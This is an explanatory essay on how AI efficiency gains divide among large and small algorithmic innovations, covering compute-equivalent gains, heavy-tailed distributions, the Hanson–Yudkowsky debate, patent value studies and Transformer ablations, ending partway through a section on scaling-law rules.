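# Large and small algorithmic innovations in AI, and what their distribution implies for automated AI research

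## How the size of an innovation is measured, and what a heavy tail is

Since about 2012, developers have improved AI systems by using far more computation for training and by finding methods that produce a better system with the same computation. An algorithmic innovation is one of these methods. It changes a model's architecture, its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), the training recipe or the rule for scaling the model up. Better training data has a similar effect, and many estimates combine data and algorithms as "algorithmic progress" or "software progress".

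Researchers disagree about how this progress divides among individual innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ask whether it came from a series of small improvements or a few large ones. The answer matters for AI systems that do AI research, because they can run many experiments at low cost. More experiments bring more progress if it is mostly an accumulation of modest improvements that inexpensive tests can reveal. But if most progress came from a few ideas that few people had, and whose value few recognised at first, a system could run a thousand experiments a day and still miss the important ideas. An essay in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, connects the same facts to the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI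 software on a fixed stock of hardware.

Much of the disagreement turns on the words "large", "small" and "heavy-tailed", whose meaning changes with the unit of measurement.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training involves running text through the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusting the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

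The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a test text. Lower is better. A scaling law is an empirical formula that ties the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, reads

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that would remain even with an infinite model and infinite text, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Gundlach and colleagues use it with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, a model of one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens costs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and reaches a loss of about 2.58. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more text, brings the loss down to about 2.32, and a further tenfold increase brings it to about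 2.13. Each tenfold step removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above E. What buys improvement, then, is the ratio by which compute grows, and not the number of FLOP added.

This literature often refers to two architectures, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. The LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, reads text in order and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size memory. The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets every position in a text draw directly on all the earlier positions and processes a whole passage at once during training. It displaced the LSTM within a few years.

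### The compute-equivalent gain

One innovation may raise accuracy on a mathematics test by ten points and another may lower the loss on a body of text by a few per cent, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem by converting both improvements into training compute. Researchers first train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C and record its performance, p. They then do the same with the innovation added and record the new performance, p\*. Finally, they estimate C′, the compute needed to reach p\* without the innovation. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one with five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

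Researchers often lack the training runs needed to find C′ exactly, so they estimate a lower bound instead. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beats the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain on those tests as a factor of more than 20.

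The measured gain depends on the test, the family of models used as the baseline, and the amount of compute at which the methods are compared. Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT, a model trained further on human instructions and preferences, with a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues account for the amount of compute by treating the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. An innovation is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f changes with C. For a scale-dependent innovation, a single published number holds only for the scale at which it was measured.

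Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A lab that uses 10^22 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as an older baseline has an effective compute of 5 × 10^22 FLOP relative to that baseline. Epoch AI describes effective compute this way but warns that the simple picture assumes the gain is the same at every scale.

### How large the total has been

The most widely cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results on two standard bodies of text for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law that also assumes effective model size and effective data grow exponentially over time. The law treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really had, and the fit determines how much more. In the NeurIPS version,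 Ho and colleagues conclude that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. The preprint gave a narrower 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

At the central rate, the total gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold. Later papers tend to quote this number for 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation, and nowhere in their data did they see one model match another with even 10,000 times less compute. The interval applies to the halving time, so it gives a very wide range for the total. Over nine years, a halving time of 22 months implies a gain of about 30-fold, and one of 2 months implies more than 10^16. Ho and colleagues say they distrust the shortest halving times.

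Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem. The fit treats all labs in a given year as equally good at algorithms, but some are better by an amount the data do not record, and labs decide how far to scale after seeing how well their methods work. If the labs with the best hidden methods also use the most text, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if labs with better methods use less text because they are already ahead. Whitfill proves the direction of the bias in a simplified model with data alone, and illustrates its size by simulation. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden quality and (log) dataset size yields an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 yields 93%. He cautions against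 taking the exact magnitudes seriously.

An argument by Whitfill suggests that the bias in the real data makes the estimated rate of progress too high. On his reading, experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues obtain about 0.04. Since the estimated rate has β in the denominator, it could be too high by a factor of about nine, or seven with the constant of 0.28 given above. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it covers only the data side of the model. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their sample. Because the factor applies to the growth rate, correcting for it would reduce the estimated gain of 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3, rather than to a ninth of its value, about 2,400. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the original estimate, concedes that the objection may be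 devastating.

Other estimates do not narrow the uncertainty much. The same essay collects published figures from about 1.1 to 300 times a year and gives its own guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 that includes progress after the main training run. In one check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute, without using a fitted model, and the range is also very wide. It seems safe to say that efficiency has risen quickly, but the total is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

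### Comparing gains that multiply

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", frequently small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

If three innovations with gains of 1.2, 2 and 10 combine fully, compute goes 1.2 × 2 × 10 = 24 times as far. Using subtraction to find the gain of 2's share gives an answer that depends on the order of the innovations. If the gain of 10 comes first and the gain of 2 second, the gain of 2 lifts the total from 10 to 20 and seems to explain 10 of the 23 units added, or 43%. If the gain of 1.2 comes first and the gain of 10 last, the same innovation lifts the total from 1.2 to 2.4 and seems to explain 5%.

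Logarithms remove the problem because they turn products into sums. The log share of an innovation is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain, and the log shares of gains that multiply always add up to 100%. The natural logarithms of 1.2, 2 and 10 are 0.18, 0.69 and 2.30, and the logarithm of their product, 24, is 3.18, so the log shares are about 6%, 22% and 72%. Logarithms are also practical because performance can rise with the logarithm of spending, as in Amodei's stylised example of a scaling law, where a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A gain of 10 adds 20 percentage points anywhere on this curve, a gain of 2 adds 6 and a gain of 1.2 adds about 1.6.

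These shares assume one gain of each size, which is not what Amodei describes. It takes about 12.6 gains of 1.2-fold to equal one tenfold gain, so frequency matters as much as size. A company that found twelve small gains, three medium ones and one very large one would get about a third of its progress from each group. Amodei gives no counts, only "frequently", "sometimes" and "every once in a while", so either small or large gains could account for most of the progress. He guesses that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year, but that pace is also consistent with both possibilities. It could come from seven or eight 1.2-fold gains a year or from a single tenfold gain every twenty months.

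His multipliers are also broader than the compute-equivalent gain, which counts FLOP, because they include ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026 by a self-described non-expert, suggests that some of these efficiency gains may be double counted. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that communication problems reduce the share of their capacity in real use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, somebody could record a multiplier of 1.5, although the company has only got the full benefit of chips already included in the figures for compute growth.

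Log shares have weaknesses too. They assume that gains multiply, which is only roughly true. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 for a set of changes whose separate gains would have multiplied to 21.7. Log shares also depend on the estimate of total progress. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7 for the Transformer and calculate its share of all algorithmic progress as log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%. If the total were only 30, the slow end of their interval, the same gain would make up nearly 60%. Uncertainty about the total therefore makes any claim about who or what contributed most of it uncertain too.

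### Exponential, lognormal and Pareto tails

The upper tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. Three laws cover most of what follows.

Under an exponential law with mean μ, the chance that a value exceeds x is e^(−x/μ). Each increase of μ in x divides this chance by about 2.7, so values far above the mean practically never occur. Under a lognormal law, the logarithm of the value follows the normal bell curve, whose standard deviation, σ, sets the spread. The product of many independent influences tends towards this shape. Under a Pareto law, or power law, the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail exponent (unrelated to the α of the scaling law). Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, however large x already is. A lower α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite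 when α is 1 or less.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The lognormal and Pareto distributions are heavy-tailed, and the exponential is the borderline case.

For a Pareto law with α above 1 there is a simple formula for concentration. The top fraction p of values begins at the threshold m × p^(−1/α). Adding up everything beyond that threshold and dividing by the overall total gives a share of

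p^(1 − 1/α).

With α = 1.16, the top 20% of values hold 80% of the total (the "80/20 rule"), and the top 1% hold 53%. With α = 2, the top 20% hold 45% and the top 1% hold 10%. The table compares these shares with those for the other two laws.

| Law | Odds of a value above 10 times the mean | Odds of a value above 100 times the mean | Share held by top 20% | Share held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
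| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3 × 10^43 | 52% | 6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1 in 395 | 1 in 6 million | 56% | 9% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 | 45% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,100 | 80% | 53% |

Concentration alone does not prove a heavy tail. The exponential law is not heavy-tailed, yet its top fifth holds half of the total, more than under a Pareto law with α = 2. The lognormal and the Pareto with α = 2 give nearly the same odds of exceeding ten times the mean. They differ clearly only at larger values, where a researcher would need many thousands of cases to see the difference. Lists of important innovations in language models have a few dozen entries at most. With so few, a researcher can show that gains are unequal but can hardly distinguish one heavy-tailed law from another.

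### Heavy-tailed factors and thin-tailed logarithms

The easiest mistake in this subject is to move between gains and their logarithms without noticing. Suppose that log gains follow an exponential law with mean μ, so that their tail is not heavy. A gain G exceeds some factor g exactly when its logarithm exceeds ln g, and the chance of that is

e^(−(ln g)/μ) = g^(−1/μ).

This is a Pareto law with smallest value 1 and exponent 1/μ. The same innovations therefore have a heavy tail when measured as factors, even though their logarithms have a thin one. With μ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so half of all factors are below 1.41, a quarter exceed 2, and one in a hundred exceeds 10. If μ reaches 1, the average factor is infinite, although the log gains still have a finite mean and variance.

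The two descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same history. If μ is 0.86, the exponent is 1.16, and the top 1% of innovations account for 53% of the sum of the factors but 6% of the sum of the logarithms. Since gains multiply, the sum of the logarithms is the right one for measuring how much past progress the best innovations explain, and the sum of the factors doesn't correspond to any real quantity. Lognormal factors can mislead in the same way, but less severely, since their logarithms follow a normal distribution, which has a thinner tail than the exponential.

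A heavy tail in the log gains themselves is a much stronger claim. If log gains followed a Pareto law with exponent 1.16, the top 1% of innovations would account for about half of the total log gain, and one discovery in a hundred could contribute more than the other ninety-nine combined. A tenfold gain among many 1.2-fold gains is not enough to establish this, because its logarithm is only 12.6 times as large as each of theirs, and the logarithms of a hundred 1.2-fold gains would add up to about eight times as much.

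From here on, "heavy-tailed" describes log gains in discussions of how much of past progress an innovation explains. It describes raw values, without logs, in discussions of the payoff of a single experiment or of quantities that add rather than multiply, such as a patent's monetary value.

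## The dispute over whether innovation comes in large or small steps

The claim that progress comes in large steps can mean any of four things: innovations are so unequal in size that a few hold much of the total value, they cluster in time with long quiet periods between bursts, a capability jumps suddenly, or a few papers or inventors receive most of the credit. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the rest, but each can be true without the others.

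Suppose a university patents one invention a year for twenty years, and one of the twenty earns 90% of the royalties. The values are very unequal, but the inventions came at a steady pace, the royalties may have built up slowly, and later patents may cite all twenty equally often. Now suppose nobody beats the leading score in a programming contest for two months, and then nine teams beat it within a week by a hundredth of a point each. These records cluster in time, but they are equally small and add up to very little, and nine teams share the credit.

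A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias gave the first nuclear bomb as an example of a sudden jump built from small steps. None of the many improvements behind it would have caused an explosion on its own, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. The jump would have been just as abrupt even if the improvements had been equally important, evenly spaced over the years and equally well recognised.

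Papers of equal merit can receive unequal credit because researchers are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations. If 1,000 equally good papers start with one citation each, and each paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has, the most cited tenth will in the long run hold about a third of all citations because of early luck.

### The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky

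The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI advances in large or small steps on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias in 2018. He calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large packages instead of many small ones, and he cares about this mainly because a team that found a large lump might jump far ahead of the others. In his view, a vast literature shows that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances, and computer science and AI have followed this pattern so far. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

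Yudkowsky thinks that a few insights can make an AI system much more capable. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier programs had learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero discarded what Yudkowsky calls the "mighty human edifice of Go knowledge" and played better than they did. He also stresses how fast it improved. In a later podcast he described this as strong evidence against Hanson's view, which he summarised as the idea that AI must progress slowly because it has to duplicate all the work of human civilisation.

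AlphaGo Zero shows that a fairly simple method can replace a large body of accumulated knowledge. It is weaker evidence about fields where practice is scarce or success is hard to judge, since Go has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of answer. He said Hanson's best argument is that such systems are still narrow and that things will change when they become general, and he asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

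Hanson replied that one large gain in AI should not much change anyone's estimate of how such gains are distributed, just as one unusually large terrorist attack or earthquake should not much change the estimates for those. He added that two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

This reply works best when the original estimate rests on many advances. Suppose that 200 past advances fit a Pareto law with an exponent of 2, so that the top 1% hold 10% of the total, and that the next advance is 100 times the smallest possible size. Refitting the law with this advance lowers the exponent only to 1.92 and raises the top 1%'s share to 11%. Two such advances in a row would be much more surprising, because under the original law the probability that any given pair would both be at least this large is one in a hundred million. But if the original estimate used only ten advances, a single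 advance of this size would lower the exponent to about 1.15 and raise the top 1%'s share to 56%.

Hanson's reply therefore depends on which comparison class is right. AlphaGo Zero adds little to the existing evidence if AI is one technology among many, but a single event can matter a lot if AI is unlike other technologies and has few earlier cases. His examples also come from distributions already known to have heavy tails, whereas someone who had expected a thin tail would have to abandon that view after one sufficiently extreme event.

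AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, takes Hanson's side on the comparison class. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. By this measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare across technologies, and the project had verified only around five such jumps. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, was a jump of this size, but argued that a single case among many areas of AI research would not make further jumps much more likely.

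The same page considers an argument close to Yudkowsky's, that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm whose discovery would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts answers that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. But this evidence concerns sudden jumps, and a very valuable innovation that spreads slowly would not produce one. The project also sets aside measures that start from zero, such as the yield of nuclear bombs.

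### How unequal the value of inventions is

Studies of how much money inventions earn do not obviously support Hanson. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight data sets on inventions and innovations from private firms and universities. In each set, the top 10% earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. In a related paper on eight such samples, Scherer and his co-authors explain that some of the data gave only ranges of value, so they estimated the top tenth's share in those cases by assuming a lognormal distribution.

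Patent fees give another estimate of how value is distributed. An owner must pay regularly to keep a patent in force, so economists can infer something about the patent's value from how long the owner keeps paying. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reproduces the results Ariel Pakes published in 1986. The top 10% of patents accounted for 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half accounted for about 2%, 3% and 7%.

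Economists agree that innovations are very unequal in value but disagree about the shape of the upper tail. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, asked the holders of German patents from 1977 that had run to full term to estimate their value. A lognormal distribution fitted the estimates better than a Pareto distribution did. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, applied extreme-value statistics to several datasets, including surveys of Dutch and British patent holders and a small set of licence revenues from Harvard University. They agree that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall but find a heavier tail at the top. For financial returns, they estimate a tail exponent of about 0.6 to 1, which is low enough that the mean may not exist.

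Hanson's claim depends on this technical disagreement. In a lognormal distribution where σ, the spread of the logarithms, is 2, the top tenth of inventions would hold 76% of the value, well within Scherer and Harhoff's range. But in a field with a million inventions, the top tenth is 100,000 inventions, and the most valuable one would typically hold only about 0.2% of the total. Value would be highly concentrated, yet no single invention would matter much. In a field with a hundred inventions, the most valuable one would typically hold about a fifth of the total.

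When a Pareto tail has an exponent below 1, however, the largest invention grows along with the total, so a larger field still depends heavily on it. With an exponent of 0.8, the total averages only about five times the value of the largest invention, whether there are a thousand inventions or a million. Scherer and Harhoff make the related point that an investor cannot diversify away much of the uncertainty in a research portfolio, even with a large number of projects.

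As Hanson words it, the claim that most value lies in many small innovations fits these data poorly. A weaker version, that no single innovation accounts for much of the value in a large field, may still be right. The lognormal fits support it, but Silverberg and Verspagen's estimates count against it.

These studies also don't rule out Hanson's view, because they measure private income, which depends on the size of the market and the strength of the patent as well as on the technical advance. The data omit the many small improvements that are never patented, and part of a valuable patent's income may come from later refinements. The patent results also can't be applied directly to AI efficiency, where gains multiply instead of adding up.

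In *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, Sornette (2007) questions the division of innovations into large and small. He infers a power-law tail exponent of about two thirds from published figures on the value of new drugs, but also reports that a power law fits a full sample of about 800 valuable patents very poorly. He suggests that if discoveries do follow a power law, there may be no "normal science" between revolutions, only revolutions of all sizes, of which people remember the largest. In an earlier paper, *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber argue that a few discoveries may supply a substantial share of all the wealth that research creates. Their evidence is weak, however, because they had no good data on research income and used film box-office revenues instead.

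### Whether citations can settle the question

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. Larger advances tend to attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have a more unequal distribution of citations. On Overcoming Bias, he quotes a review in *Science*, according to which most disciplines have nearly the same distribution, roughly a lognormal, once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its distribution should differ noticeably from the others, but Hanson expected that it would not.

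The test assumes that citations track the size of an advance. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) gives some support for this. It collected estimates of the value of 964 inventions and counted the later patents that cited them. The more valuable inventions had more citations. But the test uses the inequality of citations to measure the inequality of advances, and a correlation between citations and value is not enough to justify that.

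Silverberg and Verspagen's estimates suggest that patent citations have a much thinner tail than financial returns, with a tail exponent of about 3 to 5 against 0.6 to 1. Suppose that value is proportional to citations raised to some power k. The tail exponent for value would then be the exponent for citations divided by k. Exponents of 4 for citations and 0.8 for value would make k equal to 5, so a patent with twice as many citations would be worth 32 times as much. This is only an illustration, because the citations and the returns come from different sets of patents and the real relationship is noisy, but it shows how citations could rank inventions fairly well and still greatly understate the value of the largest ones.

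There is reason to expect the same in research papers, because a paper normally lists each source once, however much it owes to that source. If its method depends entirely on one earlier paper and only slightly on thirty others, each of the thirty-one receives one citation.

Hanson added a similar objection to his own post a little later. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose one field has a hundred advances of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and another has a hundred advances, each twice as large as the one before. The second field is far lumpier, since its largest advance is bigger than all the others combined. But if citations depend only on rank, the two fields will have identical citation curves.

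Hanson considers this unlikely and wants clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields. The patent studies do not provide it, because they compare citations with money rather than one field with another. But they weaken the test he proposed. An ordinary citation curve for machine learning would be weak evidence of the size of its largest advances. An unusual curve would be more informative, though it might also arise because researchers tend to cite papers that are already famous. In a further note, Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents in different fields might be more directly relevant, and such data would avoid much of the problem with citations.

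### Waiting times between records

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied the timing of progress across more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains. For each task, they put the solutions in order and marked every one that beat the best earlier result.

| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
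| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science (Kaggle) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science (TopCoder) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Programming contests on NP-hard problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

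In all nine domains, the waiting time until the next record, counted in attempts rather than days, had a heavy tail. Yin and Wang's fitted exponents of 2 to 3 describe the density of waiting times. They correspond to exponents of 1 to 2 for the chance of exceeding a given value, the convention used for Pareto laws above. Most attempts therefore fell in a few long periods without a record. Yin and Wang also found that the number of attempts since the last record remained a roughly constant fraction of all attempts, as a power law predicts, although they note that power laws are hard to confirm in real data.

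They also measured how fast records accumulate. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth attempt would be the best so far with probability 1/n, and the expected number of records would grow like the logarithm of n. A thousand attempts would give about 7 records and a million would give about 14. If every attempt instead had the same chance of setting a record, a thousand times as many attempts would give a thousand times as many records. The real data lie between these two cases.

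The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one, and recent records also made another more likely. Early differences between tasks therefore grew instead of averaging out, which made the long-run number of records hard to predict.

Yin and Wang explain all three patterns with a simple model. A solution has many components, and its performance is a weighted sum of their scores. With some fixed probability, an innovator makes a radical reset, drawing new random scores for all the components. Otherwise the innovator makes an incremental refinement, keeping the best solution so far and drawing a new score for one component. After a refinement succeeds, the innovator moves on to the next component, where improvement may be easier, so one success often leads to several more.

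In this model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly like n/ln n, and nearly all of them come from refinements. If half of all attempts are refinements, the leading terms of the formula give about 72 records from refinements and 3 or 4 from resets after a thousand attempts. The main predictions are the same for any mixture of the two, as long as some attempts are refinements. This explains how one model can fit such different domains, but it also means that researchers cannot infer from the three patterns how often people in a field try radical ideas.

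Yin and Wang tested two further predictions of the model. The first is that records should come faster if everyone can see and refine the best solution. In the earlier programming contests, all solutions were public from the start, while later contests kept them hidden for the first two days. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed phases over the same interval. The second prediction is that the current record holder should have a lasting advantage when solutions stay hidden. In closed data science contests, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

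None of these results, including the waiting times, measures how large the records are. A record that improves a score by a thousandth counts the same as one that doubles it, so refinements could set 95% of the records and contribute either most of the improvement or very little of it. The model cannot be used to determine which, because Yin and Wang assume that resets vary by more than the accumulated effect of refinements. The evidence on AI is also thin, because Kaggle contests supply 85% of all the attempts, the AI benchmarks average 27 attempts per task, and published benchmark results leave out many failed experiments.

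*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) measures the size and timing of advances together, using about 1.74 million records of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, the paper tracks the threshold for the top 1% of each year's products. It counts a year as a substantial advance if this threshold exceeded its previous high by more than about 26%. Of the episodes of substantial advance, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

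The second figure partly reflects how M'Hamdi and Jeong chose the periods. Each period starts with a year that passed the 26% threshold, while the next two years could bring any gain or none. The first year would therefore tend to hold more than a third of the improvement even if gains came at random. The data also record finished products rather than the separate ideas behind them. If a manufacturer puts several years of small engineering improvements into one new component, the catalogue will show a single large step.

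## Which innovations made language models more efficient

Researchers can measure how much one innovation contributes to a language model's efficiency by taking a modern model, putting back the older version of one component, training the result from scratch and seeing how much more compute it needs. Catalogues of finished products can't isolate individual ideas in this way. Gundlach and colleagues used this method on several well-known innovations, and also trained older and newer designs at a range of sizes to see whether the gains change with scale. They conclude that most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. They put the total gain at 6,930-fold in the first version of their paper, in November 2025, and lowered it to 3,360-fold in the revised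 version.

### Undoing one change at a time

The ablations use a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates for each variant, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached.

| Component | Purpose | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
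|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Adjusts the parameters during training | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Lets each layer compute more than a weighted sum | GELU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
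| Formula for normalization | As in the first row | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

All of these gains are below a factor of 2, and the estimates are rough. In other experiments, the gain from rotary encoding ranged from 10% to 70%. Gundlach and colleagues see a highly skewed distribution in results of this kind, but six numbers are weak evidence for one. The two largest gains make up about 64% of the sum of the six logarithms. If six numbers were drawn at random from an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, the two largest would make up 65% of the sum on average.

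The gains also do not multiply. The team tested this by building a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern design should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The figures mentioned earlier, 7.9 measured against 21.7 predicted, compare the modern design with the LSTM. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the shortfall seems to come almost entirely from the four small changes, not the change of architecture.

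Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. An ablation has the same problem, since it removes one part from a system whose other parts work best with it. Suppose an old model needs 200 units of compute to reach some loss, a new model with two improvements needs 100, and a model with either improvement alone needs 180. Removing either improvement from the new model raises the compute needed from 100 to 180 units, so each appears to give a gain of 1.8. Multiplying these gains gives 3.24, but the true gain is 2.

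Multiplying the gains can also underestimate the combined effect. If both improvements solve the same problem, a model with either one might need only 110 units. Each ablation would then show a gain of 1.1, and the product, 1.21, would be far too low. The measured shortfall therefore suggests that these particular changes mostly depend on one another.

The size of the shortfall is unclear. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Estimates from individual training runs are instead 2.7 for the step from Retro to modern and 5.9 for the step from LSTM to modern. On those estimates, the four small changes together achieve nearly what their separate gains predict, and the shortfall appears in the change of architecture instead. With either set of figures, multiplying the gains from a list of ablations would overstate what the listed innovations achieved together.

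### A gap that widens with compute

The small-scale experiments leave most of the measured progress unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues account for less than a tenfold gain with their own ablations and less than another tenfold with estimates from the literature. The combined gain is under 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000-fold. One possible reason for the gap is that some innovations improve efficiency much more in large models than in small ones.

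The team therefore trained families of models of increasing size: one-layer LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers. The Transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each family they fitted the curve

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

to the best loss reached at each amount of compute C. The constant 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove, and the exponent a determines how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. They found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

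Small differences between exponents have large effects over a wide range of compute. Take a Transformer with exponent b, trained with compute C, and ask how much compute an LSTM with exponent a would need to reach the same loss. Setting the two formulas equal and dividing the LSTM's compute by C gives a gain of

k × C^(b/a − 1),

where k is a constant. For the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, b/a − 1 is about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. With equal exponents the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

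The experiments show the start of this growth. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gaps between the Retro and modern Transformers and between the two optimizers changed little with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the small changes as scale-invariant and the move from LSTM to Transformer as scale-dependent.

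### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed training budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended putting most of any increase in the budget into model size. Under its rule, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute then calls for a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text.

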